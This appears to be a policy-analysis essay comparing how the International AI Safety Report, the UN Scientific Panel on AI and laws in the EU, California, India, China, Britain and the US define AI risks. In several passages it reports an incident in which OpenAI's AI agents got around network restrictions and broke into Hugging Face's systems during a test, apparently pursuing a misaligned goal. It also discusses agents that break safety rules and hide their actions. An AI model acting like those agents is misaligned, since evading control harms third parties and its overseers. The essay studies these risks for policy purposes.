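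- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a serious crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The law applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. The largest developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, and the law protects employees who raise concerns.

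SB 53 leaves out almost all of the experts' third category, systemic risks. Because it covers only harm from a single incident, it excludes harm that builds up gradually, such as falling demand for young writers, however large the total. It also excludes everyday unreliability, unless one mistake causes enormous harm. The law covers the most extreme cases of malicious use and malfunctions, and places the duties for both on the developer.

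One item in the Californian law improves on the report's categories. It describes a cyberattack that an AI model carries out without meaningful human oversight, which is very close to what OpenAI's agents did ten months later, in July 2026. That event didn't fit well under any of the report's headings. However, the law counts such an attack as a catastrophic risk only at a scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

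### India and China carve the problem differently

India's AI Governance Guidelines, which its electronics and IT ministry published in November 2025, list six kinds of risk: malicious use, bias and discrimination, transparency failures, systemic risks, loss of control, and threats to national security. Three of these resemble headings in the report. The guidelines give bias its own category, but the report's 2026 edition dropped that category three months later.

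The Indian text uses "systemic risk" in yet another sense. Its examples are disruptions to the AI supply chain caused by market concentration or geopolitical instability. A country that buys its advanced chips and many of its models from abroad has good reason to worry about losing access to them. The report's systemic risks come instead from heavy use of AI.

Balaraman Ravindran, who chaired the committee that drafted the guidelines, was also India's nominee to the report's Expert Advisory Panel. Haas would expect a government with a network member in that position to move towards the network's account. The overlap in vocabulary fits that expectation, but the committee's recommendations fit it less well. The committee recommended relying mainly on existing laws and voluntary measures for now, and wanted a risk framework based on evidence of actual harm in India. That is one answer to the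 evidence dilemma, but it gives little weight to the risks for which such evidence would arrive latest.

China also has three categories of AI risk, which at first sight resemble the report's malfunctions, malicious use and systemic risks. A national standards committee published the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024. That version separated risks inherent in the technology from risks in its application. A second version, published a year later, added "derivative" risks, which are the wider effects of AI applications on society, ethics and the environment. The resemblance therefore grew after the report's first full edition came out.

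But the Chinese framework sorts risks by the stage at which they arise, not by whether anyone meant harm. If a criminal tampers with a model's training data, the framework classes the risk as inherent because the weakness is in the technology. The report's category of malfunctions is therefore a poor match for the framework's inherent risks. The timing is also weak evidence of borrowing, since dividing a technology's risks into the machine, its use and its effects on society is obvious.

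The two do agree about loss of control. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025), a report for the World Internet Conference, describes the framework as one of several Chinese documents that together propose guidelines for trustworthy AI to address this risk. It also describes China's rules for generated content, which require measures such as labels and safety assessments. Unlike the framework, which is guidance, these rules are binding, so a Chinese company's legal duties depend much more on what its system publishes than on which category of risk is involved.

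### Security in Britain and the United States

When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the government named chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as concerns. All of these fall under malicious use in the International AI Safety Report. The government also set up a team with the interior ministry to work on criminal misuse, and said the institute would not focus on freedom of speech.

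A year later, malicious use also took up a larger share of the 2026 edition, but only because the writers cut other topics. The larger share therefore doesn't show that the British government changed the report, even though the institute supplies most of the report's secretariat. Nor can the government have been copying the 2026 edition, because it narrowed its priorities first. The institute remained interested in malfunctions after its name changed, and by November 2026 it was warning the prime minister about loss of control.

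US federal policy overlaps with one part of the report and rejects another. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, and the administration's AI Action Plan that July was mainly about winning a global race. But the plan asked a federal centre to test the most advanced models for national security risks, including cyberattacks and help with weapons. The administration had therefore already accepted much of what the report classes as malicious use when it declined to endorse the 2026 report. The plan also called for the government's voluntary AI risk framework to drop its references to misinformation, diversity and climate change.

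### Why duties follow the developer

The third degree of uptake may be missing because the report's categories are a poor basis for duties. Legislators have to decide in advance who must do what, but it is often clear only afterwards whether a harm came from malicious use or a malfunction. A developer deciding whether to release a model that can write working cyberattacks doesn't know whether a criminal will use that ability or an AI agent will use it unprompted. Much of the testing and security the model needs is the same in both cases.

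The EU and California both first consider how much computing power was used to train a model, then give its developer one set of duties covering several causes of harm. Sorting harms by cause is more useful after they have happened.

For the report's systemic risks, an AI law may have nobody to assign a duty to. The remedies, such as training or taxes, belong in education and budget laws, so their absence from an AI law is weak evidence that a government has rejected this category of risk.

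### Do the same words refer to the same thing?

Different laws could still share a definition of the problem if they used terms such as "safety" in the same way. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) tested whether they do, using official texts from the EU, the United States and China from 2023 to 2025, including the AI Act, Biden's executive order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative.

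They treated set phrases such as "high risk" as single terms and used a program to scan each text in 15-word windows. They linked terms that appeared in the same window to form a network, leaving out links so weak that they could be due to the terms being common. They then made three measurements.

*Degree centrality* is the share of other terms in the network that a term connects with, and it shows what the texts are mainly about. *Eigenvector centrality* is high for a term that connects with other high-scoring terms. Guo and Zhang use eigenvector centrality to find the mechanisms through which a government acts.

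The third measurement shows which words appear near "safety" more often than chance would predict. Suppose "safety" and "health" each appear in one window out of 10. By chance they would share one window in 100. If they actually share one in 20, that is five times as many, and the score is the logarithm of 5 divided by the logarithm of 20, or about 0.54. A score of 0 means the two words appear together only as often as chance predicts, and a score of 1 means neither ever appears without the other.

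| | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most connected term | High risk (0.37) | Risk (0.39) | *Anquan*, safety or security (0.29) |
| Leading term for how government acts | Conformity assessment (0.46) | Education (0.44) | Generated content (0.48) |
| Word most closely tied to "safety" | Health (0.52) | Robustness (0.38) | Stability (0.24) |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same words for different things. The EU treats AI as a product that can be certified, the United States as a system that engineers can improve, and China as part of society's infrastructure. On this view, a Chinese official and a European official could agree that AI must be safe even though one is thinking of public order and the other is thinking of a product that doesn't injure its users.

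The study is good evidence that governments using the same words may not mean the same thing by them, but it goes too far in calling the three sets of rules "mutually unintelligible". Part of the Chinese result comes from the language, because *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". The study also compares different kinds of document, and a product law will naturally mention conformity assessment more than an executive order does, even if both governments fear the same harm. By the time the study came out, Trump had revoked the American order in its sample.

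The EU's code and California's law on advanced models both cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so a company that has assessed these risks for one regulator has done much of the work for the other. Governments seem to agree more about a short list of extreme dangers than about what "safety" means for everything else.

### Experts without lasting influence

Kalish (2025) examines why AI safety experts have not had more effect on the two leading AI powers, the United States and China. In *Existential Risk*, his thesis at William & Mary, he applies the theory of epistemic communities to both countries between 2015 and 2024. He finds that AI safety researchers and advocates had many of the features of such a community but did not achieve lasting influence in either country.

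In the United States, the Biden administration was at first open to safety regulation, but the experts were then sidelined by political fragmentation, pressure to deregulate and renewed interest in AI as a strategic asset. In China, experts took part in official institutions and the state supported ethical principles for AI, but policy put ideological conformity and national security first. Kalish concludes that governments can sideline even a strong community of experts when its aims conflict with their ideas of power and competition.

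This supports Krebs's objection that experts matter only when powerful states want them to. It also fits Haas's expectation that a definition loses influence after a change of government if its supporters don't hold lasting posts. But Kalish's study covers national governments and ends in 2024, before the EU's code and California's law. In both places, people connected with the report advised on the rules, and developers now have legal duties concerning some of the dangers those people had warned about. The experts had more success with the EU and California than with the US federal government, but most of the American developers they wanted to regulate are based in California.

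## What did the UN's scientific panel on AI do with the same problem?

Since early 2026, governments have had a second group of scientists to consult about AI, the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Scientific Panel). Yoshua Bengio co-chairs it and also chairs the International AI Safety Report. The two groups draw on much of the same research but have different mandates and memberships. If they define the problem differently, the evidence and Bengio's views can't fully explain why.

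### How governments set up the panel

In September 2024 a UN advisory body recommended a scientific panel on AI, similar to those on climate change and atomic radiation. Spain and Costa Rica led months of negotiations. According to CSIS, many governments stressed states' right to shape the panel, while many Western governments wanted an independent process that chose experts on merit.

Resolution 79/325, which created the panel, was a compromise. The General Assembly appoints the 40 members, but they serve in a personal capacity for three years and promise not to take instructions from any government. The Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus in August 2025 and approved the members in a vote the following February. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said the panel would let countries take part on an equal footing, whatever their technological capacity (Newswav's *UN creates first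 global AI safety panel*).

The first report by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) lists members from 37 countries, eight of them in Africa. The United States, China and Germany have two members each, and the other countries have one each. The two Americans don't represent the US government, so their membership is not evidence that the administration supports the panel. Balaraman Ravindran, India's nominee to the International AI Safety Report's Expert Advisory Panel, is also a member of the UN panel.

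Bengio has less power on the UN panel than over the International AI Safety Report, where he is Chair and makes the final decision on scope and wording. He co-leads the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, and its text has to reflect a "broad consensus" among the members, though nobody has to endorse every point. Governments do not approve the text of either report.

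The panel's mandate covers the "opportunities, risks and impacts" of AI, whereas the International AI Safety Report concentrates on the risks of general-purpose systems. The panel also discusses systems built for one task, so it could examine an algorithm that only ranks job applicants, which the report excludes. However, the resolution limits the panel to the non-military domain.

Including opportunities broadens the definition of the problem, because missing out on AI's benefits then counts as a harm to a country. AI has helped to screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. For a health minister elsewhere, the lack of such a programme may be a bigger problem than any AI malfunction. The panel adds that the screening prevented blindness because a care network already existed to treat the patients it found, so buying the software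 alone would not be enough.

### Seven domains beside three categories

The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, three months after it began work. It had met once in person, for three days, and held more than 60 meetings online. The report has seven "domains", which are areas of life and policy rather than causes of harm.

| UN domain | Risks it shares with the AI report's 2026 categories | Other subjects |
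|---|---|---|
| AI science, advances and trajectories | None in particular | Trends in capabilities; limits of language models |
| Societal applications | None in particular | Benefits in science, health, education and agriculture |
| Economic implications | Labour market (systemic) | Productivity; market concentration; who gets the gains |
| Security, systems and environment | Cyberattacks (malicious use); loss of control (malfunctions) | Energy, water, minerals and electronic waste |
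| Human rights, information and democracy | Influence and manipulation (malicious use) | Privacy; discrimination; surveillance |
| Cultural and individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety | Human autonomy (systemic); sexual images made with AI (malicious use) | Languages and cultures that AI serves badly |
| Management, governance and reliability | Reliability (malfunctions) | Whether governance works; countries' capacity to govern AI |

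The panel splits malicious use across three domains. Biological and chemical weapons have a section in the International AI Safety Report, but the panel doesn't give them a domain. It discusses them mainly in a list of subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, and it covers only non-state attackers.

The UN panel covers five of the six topics that Bengio's team dropped from the 2026 International AI Safety Report: bias, privacy, the environment, market concentration and the global divide. It mentions the sixth, copyright, only in passing. The coverage is uneven. The environment, for example, gets one bullet point among the findings and another in the list of evidence gaps.

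The panel gives the global divide much more attention. Three of its eight general findings concern who has the means to build and shape AI. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI computing clusters, and China has 15%. The panel also cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, take no part in the main discussions on governing AI. On this account, a country can have full access to AI and still have a problem, because foreign companies decide which languages the AI works in and which safeguards it has.

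Sorting by domain can also change what appears to have caused a harm. In Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". Under the AI report's headings, this is a reliability failure, which the developer should fix by building a better model. The panel discusses it under culture, as one result of an industry that builds mainly for English and a few other languages. It considers remedies such as investing in language data and giving the countries concerned a greater role.

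Persuasion is a similar case. The International AI Safety Report classes manipulation as malicious use, which suggests a person using AI to spread propaganda. The panel puts more weight on how companies design their products. It cites research in which further training made a model up to 51% more persuasive, and it notes that algorithms built to hold people's attention spread polarising content. It calls a shift "from content moderation to system architecture" the most urgent change needed in governance. This comes close to a recommendation, although the panel's mandate is to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive".

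The panel also thinks evaluators should test the whole deployed system, including its tools, environment and users. Dobbe had criticised the 2025 International AI Safety Report for leaving users out of its definition of a system.

The disadvantage of domains is that they can put very different causes under one heading. Under child safety, the panel mentions both offenders who adapt open models to produce abuse images and developers whose training data included such images by accident. A child protection minister can find both in one place, but the police can arrest only the offenders. The AI report's categories make the difference between these causes clearer.

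In the statements Xinhua quotes from the report's launch, the co-chairs emphasised different causes. Bengio warned that science cannot guarantee AI won't cause catastrophic harm, "either on its own or due to malicious users", which covers two of the International AI Safety Report's three categories. Ressa said that the forces driving AI forward are not the ones that will deliver its benefits, which suggests she sees the industry's incentives as a cause.

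### What governments said in Geneva

Five days after the launch, the UN opened its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. The resolution that created the panel also set up this meeting, where the panel presents its findings. Brookings calls it the first international forum on AI to bring together all 193 member states.

The organisers had received more than 1,500 written submissions over the previous six months. Only governments gave first place to capacity-building, which means helping countries develop their own skills, computing power and institutions. Most other groups put safety first. Governments may have chosen capacity-building partly because they think the UN can help with it, and they may prefer to deal with safety in national law. Even so, their ranking fits the panel's findings on the global divide much better than the 2026 AI report. The panel's report can't have caused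 this preference, because the consultation came before it.

The American position had softened slightly in form. At the UN in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI and called existential risk an "ideological fixation". The United States then stayed away from the launch of the Dialogue. It took part in Geneva, but only at working level. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser from the same office, spoke there about adoption, economic growth and deployment that preserves liberty, none of which is a risk in the AI report's sense.

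The EU's representative asked for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. China had backed a global framework at the UN the previous year, arguing that AI governance should not become a game for a "club of wealthy nations". It was also building an alternative, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it had proposed. Later in July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the organization, which will probably have its headquarters in Shanghai.

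At a private discussion of the summer's summits, some participants said that the panel's report had widened the UN's account of AI beyond capacity-building to include safety and security. Others found the Geneva meeting too abstract. The Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027, so governments will have to renew the mandate if they want a regular place to discuss the panel's work.

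### The September brief on loss of control

The July report listed possible subjects for shorter "thematic briefs", including the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance. The first brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, was instead about the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. The panel published it on 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York.

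The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), defines loss of control as a situation in which humans "cannot reliably direct, constrain or ...". The International AI Safety Report's definition is narrower because it also requires that nobody has a clear way to regain control. The UN wording is closer to that of the EU code of practice. The three definitions differ even though Bengio helped to lead the work on all three documents.

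Whether the attack meets the UN definition depends on how strictly one reads the definition. OpenAI failed to constrain its agents, but Hugging Face stopped them. The panel calls the attack a warning about one possible route to loss of control, which suggests the panel does not count it as a full case.

Bengio said that three conditions had come together outside a laboratory: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The panel's immediate lesson is that someone overlooked basic cybersecurity and that safeguards were not keeping up with capabilities. The panel worries more about how developers now train agents, because the training can give agents their own goals, and they may then break safety rules they understand and cover up what they did. Better isolation would address the cybersecurity failure, but it might not help for long against agents that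 understand the safeguards and plan around them. Stopping this attack therefore does not assure that people can control more capable agents.

The panel does not estimate how likely severe loss of control is or when it might happen. It also refuses to treat this uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable. This is sensible, since a lack of past catastrophes is weak evidence about systems that nobody has built yet. But the panel gives ministers no way to compare the risk with others that compete for the same money. The panel also seems to have wanted to avoid alarm. Deccan Chronicle's *Facts Over Fear* (2026) reported the next day that the panel had warned against "apocalyptic" rhetoric about AI.

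According to the panel, AI safety may be turning into a question of "collective security", and not only of how companies govern themselves. Collective security, one of the UN's founding purposes, is the idea that a threat to one state concerns all of them. The panel argues that a failure in one company can spread across borders, and that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern. If governments accept this, responsibility extends beyond developers to states acting together, and sharing incident reports becomes an obvious remedy. The panel offers this as a possibility and makes no recommendation. It reviews methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options.

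In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) dispute this account of the cause, arguing that the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do. They say harmful shortcuts were the logical result because the company gave the agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways to reach it and enforced few limits. They would rather rely on corporate liability, which doesn't require anyone to settle whether AI could cause human extinction. They also criticise the panel for reading human motives into the agents' written reasoning, as when it suggests that some agents "willingly" gave up a reward for the benefit of the group.

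The warning about motives is fair, because a written explanation may not reflect what produced an action. But investigators can establish that the agents got around network restrictions and broke into another company's systems without trusting the agents' explanations. The panel also addresses the company's conduct. It names poor cybersecurity as the immediate lesson and discusses liability, noting that courts would have to decide what caused the harm and what counts as reasonable care. Evidence about how training produces such behaviour could help courts decide, so research on misalignment may make it easier to hold a company liable.

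### A division of labour or a choice of definitions?

Bengio and colleagues say they narrowed the 2026 AI report partly to divide the work with other assessments, including the panel's. The panel has since taken up most of the topics they dropped. This roughly matches earlier proposals for a broad UN report alongside a narrower one, but nobody seems to have planned the division in detail. The 2026 report came out in early February, before the panel first met, so its writers could not know how fully the panel would cover those topics.

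The two groups rarely contradict each other on facts. The UN experts repeatedly cite the 2026 International AI Safety Report and have adopted its term "evidence dilemma". Participants in the discussion Brookings organised thought the two reports were helping to bring governments' views of the risks closer together. They mentioned jobs, biosecurity, autonomy, deepfake harassment and cyberattacks as concerns that appear in both reports.

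Governments that agree on the facts can still define the problem differently. Suppose a finance minister has $100 million to spend on AI policy. The International AI Safety Report gives the minister good reasons to pay for testing and cyber defences. The UN report supports those too, but also gives reasons to spend on computers, language data and teacher training. Either way, the minister can cite a scientific assessment led by Bengio.

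The governments that ranked capacity-building first in Geneva have an obvious reason to prefer the UN account, although there is no evidence yet that any of them has used one report against the other. The September brief makes such a choice harder, because a government that cites the UN panel on the global divide must now explain why it ignores the panel on loss of control.

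## Would governments have defined the problem this way without the report?

Most of what governments agree on about AI risk predates both scientific reports. Researchers were already sorting the risks into misuse and accidents in 2019, and Britain published a three-part list before Bengio's team was formed. We can credit the International AI Safety Report only with what it added to these earlier classifications.

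### Where the three categories came from

In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) described dividing AI risks into misuse and accidents as the prevailing approach. They objected that this approach considers only the last step before the harm, when a person misuses the technology or a system fails. They wanted analysts to also consider *structure*, the incentives and surroundings in which people make decisions.

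Their example was the First World War. On one interpretation, which historians still debate, Europe's interlocking railway timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped start the war. Nobody misused the railways, and they worked as intended. For AI, they mentioned lost jobs, monopolies and the erosion of privacy, all of which later appeared under systemic risks in the report's first two editions.

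But Zwetsloot and Dafoe used structure to explain accidents too, not only as a separate category of risk. One of their examples was the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake and that engineers had switched off the emergency braking. The engineers feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look worse than its rivals, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. A later post, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, makes explicit that structural risks overlap with the other two kinds.

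The AI report turned part of this way of looking at risks into a category called "systemic risks". The category includes AI's effects on society but leaves out how competition affects the people who build AI. Under the report's categories, the Uber crash would probably count as a reliability problem.

"Malfunctions" also replaced "accidents", a word that people understand differently. In the online discussion *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Another participant apparently thought that negligence should not count as an accident. "Malfunction" avoids this disagreement because it describes the machine, but it leaves no category for negligence.

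The closest predecessor of the report is the UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the Bletchley summit. Britain released it on 26 October 2023, and the announcement, the UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, mentions intelligence assessments among its sources. The paper has three headings for risks: societal harms, misuse and loss of control. Seven months later, Bengio's interim report kept most of the subjects but moved several of them:

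| Subject | UK paper, October 2023 | Interim report, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, weapons, disinformation | Misuse | Malicious use |
| Loss of control | A heading of its own | Malfunctions |
| Bias | Societal harms | Malfunctions |
| Jobs | Societal harms | Systemic risks |
| Market concentration | Cross-cutting risk factor | Systemic risks |
| Environment, copyright, global AI divide | No section | Systemic risks |

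The UK paper had already suggested a reason to reclassify bias. It noted that discrimination can be an alignment problem, because the system behaves in a way its developers did not intend.

Moving loss of control into the "malfunction" category changed its meaning more. The paper said that AI systems might actively seek influence, or that people might gradually hand over decisions because the systems are cheap and effective, until those decisions become too hard to take back. "Malfunction" describes the first case well, but the second may happen without anything breaking.

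Some of the section titles also match, since both documents have a section on "dual use science risks" and another on "cross-cutting" risk factors. Four of the UK paper's eight expert reviewers, who commented on the paper but didn't write it, also worked on the interim report. Bengio chaired it, and Arvind Narayanan, Paul Christiano and John McDermid were senior advisers. This overlap means that the interim report was closer to a revision of the UK paper than to a fresh start.

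### What other lists would have made central

The report's writers had other ways to define the problem. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), published by the Center for AI Safety, named four sources of catastrophe: malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs. Mazeika later joined the interim report's writing group, so the group very likely knew about this list.

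"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks", by Hendrycks and colleagues, would have made competition and bad management central to the definition. It compares AI developers with the organisations behind the Chernobyl and Challenger disasters, and recommends internal and external audits, several layers of defence and strong information security. An official who had organised a policy around its list of risks would have had a heading for the failed test at OpenAI two and a half years before the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which has no such heading. The drawback is that the list covers only catastrophes, so it leaves out smaller harms such as a scam that costs a pensioner £5,000.

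The MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of risks that researchers compiled from many earlier frameworks, has seven domains:

- discrimination and toxicity
- privacy and security
- misinformation
- malicious actors and misuse
- human-computer interaction
- socioeconomic and environmental harms
- AI system safety, failures and limitations

Loss of control falls within the last of these domains, while discrimination and privacy each help to define a domain. A government that started from this list would have found it harder to treat bias as a subject for others to handle. The repository also classifies causes separately, by whether a human or an AI system caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and whether it came before or after deployment. The attack on Hugging Face fits this classification quite well, as something an AI system did in pursuit of a goal before deployment. But the repository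 appeared only in 2024, after the interim report, so governments could not have used it at Bletchley.

A government can also classify AI by application. The European Commission proposed this in 2021, and the AI Act bans some uses, places strict duties on "high-risk" ones such as hiring, requires openness about others such as chatbots, and leaves most of the rest alone. This approach focuses on the people affected and the organisation using the system. It works badly for general-purpose AI because a developer cannot know every use in advance, so EU legislators added separate rules for general-purpose models.

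The choice of list matters a great deal for some cases:

| Classification | Software that unfairly rejects job applicants | AI agents that attack a company during a test |
|---|---|---|
| AI report, 2026 edition | No section | Partly cyberattacks, partly malfunctions |
| Center for AI Safety | Outside its scope | Organisational risks and rogue AIs |
| MIT repository | Discrimination and toxicity | AI system safety, failures and limitations |
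| EU risk tiers | High risk | No tier; separate rules cover general-purpose models |

Britain, too, says it prefers to classify most AI by application. In a parliamentary answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026) said the government believes that regulators should deal with the vast majority of AI systems "at the point of use". So Britain, which supplies most of the report's secretariat, applies the report's approach to a small minority of AI systems at most.

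### How to trace an influence

*Process tracing* is a method of judging causes within a single case. A researcher reconstructs the steps between a suspected cause and an outcome and asks how likely each piece of evidence would be under each rival explanation.

Timing rules out the idea that the AI Act copied the report. But when a policy came after the report, that is only weak evidence that the report influenced it, because most of what happens after a report is published is unrelated to it.

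If drafters repeat an unusual phrase from the report, that is strong evidence that they borrowed from it, but the phrase's absence is only weak evidence that they did not. Suppose a researcher starts with even odds of borrowing, and expects the phrase from 40% of drafters who borrowed and 2% of those who did not. Finding the phrase raises the odds to 0.40/0.02, or 20 to 1, which makes borrowing about 95% likely. Not finding it lowers the odds only to 0.60/0.98, which leaves borrowing 38% likely. A phrase that the report shares with the Bletchley Declaration, such as "misuse", is about equally likely whether or not drafters borrowed, so it barely changes the odds.

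The two explanations therefore predict different things about a policy text:

| Evidence | If the report shaped the text | If both drew on a common source |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts | The idea enters after an edition comes out | The idea is in earlier drafts |
| Wording | Phrases that only the report uses | Phrases from Bletchley or earlier |
| Odd choices | Bias and loss of control both under malfunctions | Bias among societal harms, loss of control separate |
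| Later changes | New drafts follow new editions | Drafts ignore new editions |
| Officials' notes | They discuss the report | They discuss the older source |

### "Evidence dilemma" in California

California is a good place to try this, because the documents are public and the steps are close together.

The idea behind "evidence dilemma" was circulating before the phrase reached California. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) quotes several calls from 2024 for governments to wait for good evidence before adopting drastic measures. One came from seventeen researchers who wanted such measures to meet "a high evidentiary standard". *Pitfalls* replies that waiting for evidence can make that evidence harder to gather.

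In January 2025, the first full edition of the AI report described the choice between acting early and waiting as a dilemma. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) clearly borrowed from it that June. It quoted that description and the passage around it, crediting the source. It also put bias and loss of control under malfunctions, as the AI report did and the UK paper had not.

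Given the citation, the simplest explanation is that the phrase came from the document, but it could also have come from conversation. Bommasani had been in the interim report's writing group in 2024, and Bengio reviewed the Californian draft of March 2025.

The phrase was part of the argument made by Bommasani and colleagues, who used the lack of evidence to justify policies that would produce more evidence, including public disclosure, access for outside researchers and incident reporting. The month after they finished, Senator Scott Wiener amended SB 53, California's bill on advanced AI, to incorporate their findings, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. A California Assembly analysis also describes the bill as an attempt to implement their recommendations.

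The law's opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), do not include the phrase "evidence dilemma". Legislators were evidently willing to borrow language, since they copied a sentence about a "robust and transparent evidence environment" almost word for word from the Californian experts.

Another piece of wording got as far as the law. In May 2024 the interim report listed future risks as large-scale effects on the labour market, "AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks", and society losing control. The Californian experts repeated the list in the same order. The law's findings left out the labour market but kept the other risks, warning of malicious uses and malfunctions, "including artificial intelligence-enabled hacking, biological attacks, and loss of control".

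The International AI Safety Report very probably influenced a sentence in a Californian statute, but that sentence imposes no duties. The statute's duties depend on its definition of catastrophic risk, which resembles the aims of the vetoed SB 1047. According to the California Assembly analysis, the new bill was much narrower than SB 1047 and relied on transparency. The Californian experts seem to have changed how the law addresses the danger more than how it defines it, and the AI report doesn't recommend any remedies.

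California's exclusions did not come from the AI report either. Bommasani and colleagues left out jobs and the environmental effects of data centres because they understood the governor's request to be about frontier models. The edition of the AI report that was current at the time covered both.

Legislators also wrote duties for badly managed companies, although none of the report's headings cover them. According to AGORA's copy, the law requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from their own internal use of a model, including the risk that the model gets around oversight, and to send the state regular summaries of their assessments.

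### Would something else have done the same job?

Governments would probably have defined the most severe dangers this way without the report. They had named misuse and loss of control at Bletchley before it existed, and the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) says the first discussion there was about the misuse of frontier AI. The US government, which declined to endorse the 2026 edition, was already planning to test advanced models for some of the same dangers, so it didn't need the report to learn about them.

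The report arguably made a real contribution, because the three-way split was only one of several options. The UK discussion paper carried a notice that it represented neither government policy nor its reviewers' views, whereas a summit mandated the report and some 30 countries nominated advisers to it. Bommasani and colleagues chose the report as their starting point because they considered it a high-quality international effort to build expert consensus. They would have had less reason to start from the UK paper.

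The report's official standing doesn't guarantee that politicians will cite it. On 29 January 2025 Kyle (2025), then Britain's technology secretary, sent the first full edition to Chi Onwurah, the chair of the science committee. Twenty months later, she wrote a letter about the attack on Hugging Face and didn't mention the report.

Regular publication may have mattered more, because a discussion paper from 2023 would have gone out of date within months, while each new edition of the report brought the three categories back to officials' attention. This is plausible but hard to prove, since the July attack would have revived interest in loss of control anyway.

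The report's power to define "emerging risk" is its most distinctive contribution, and so far the least tested. Bengio and colleagues kept jobs and dropped copyright, a choice that the Bletchley Declaration, which they cite, did not require. If a future law drew the line in the same place, it would be strong evidence of the report's influence, since no earlier source draws it there. Burnham's proposal for the G20 draws a different line because it leaves out systemic risks.

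The experts would have been harder to replace than the report. Without any edition of it, Bengio could still have helped write the EU's code and reviewed California's draft, and Bommasani could have been one of that draft's lead writers. They would probably have warned of much the same dangers, but a sceptical legislator would have had to take their word for it, without a text that experts from 30 countries had already checked.
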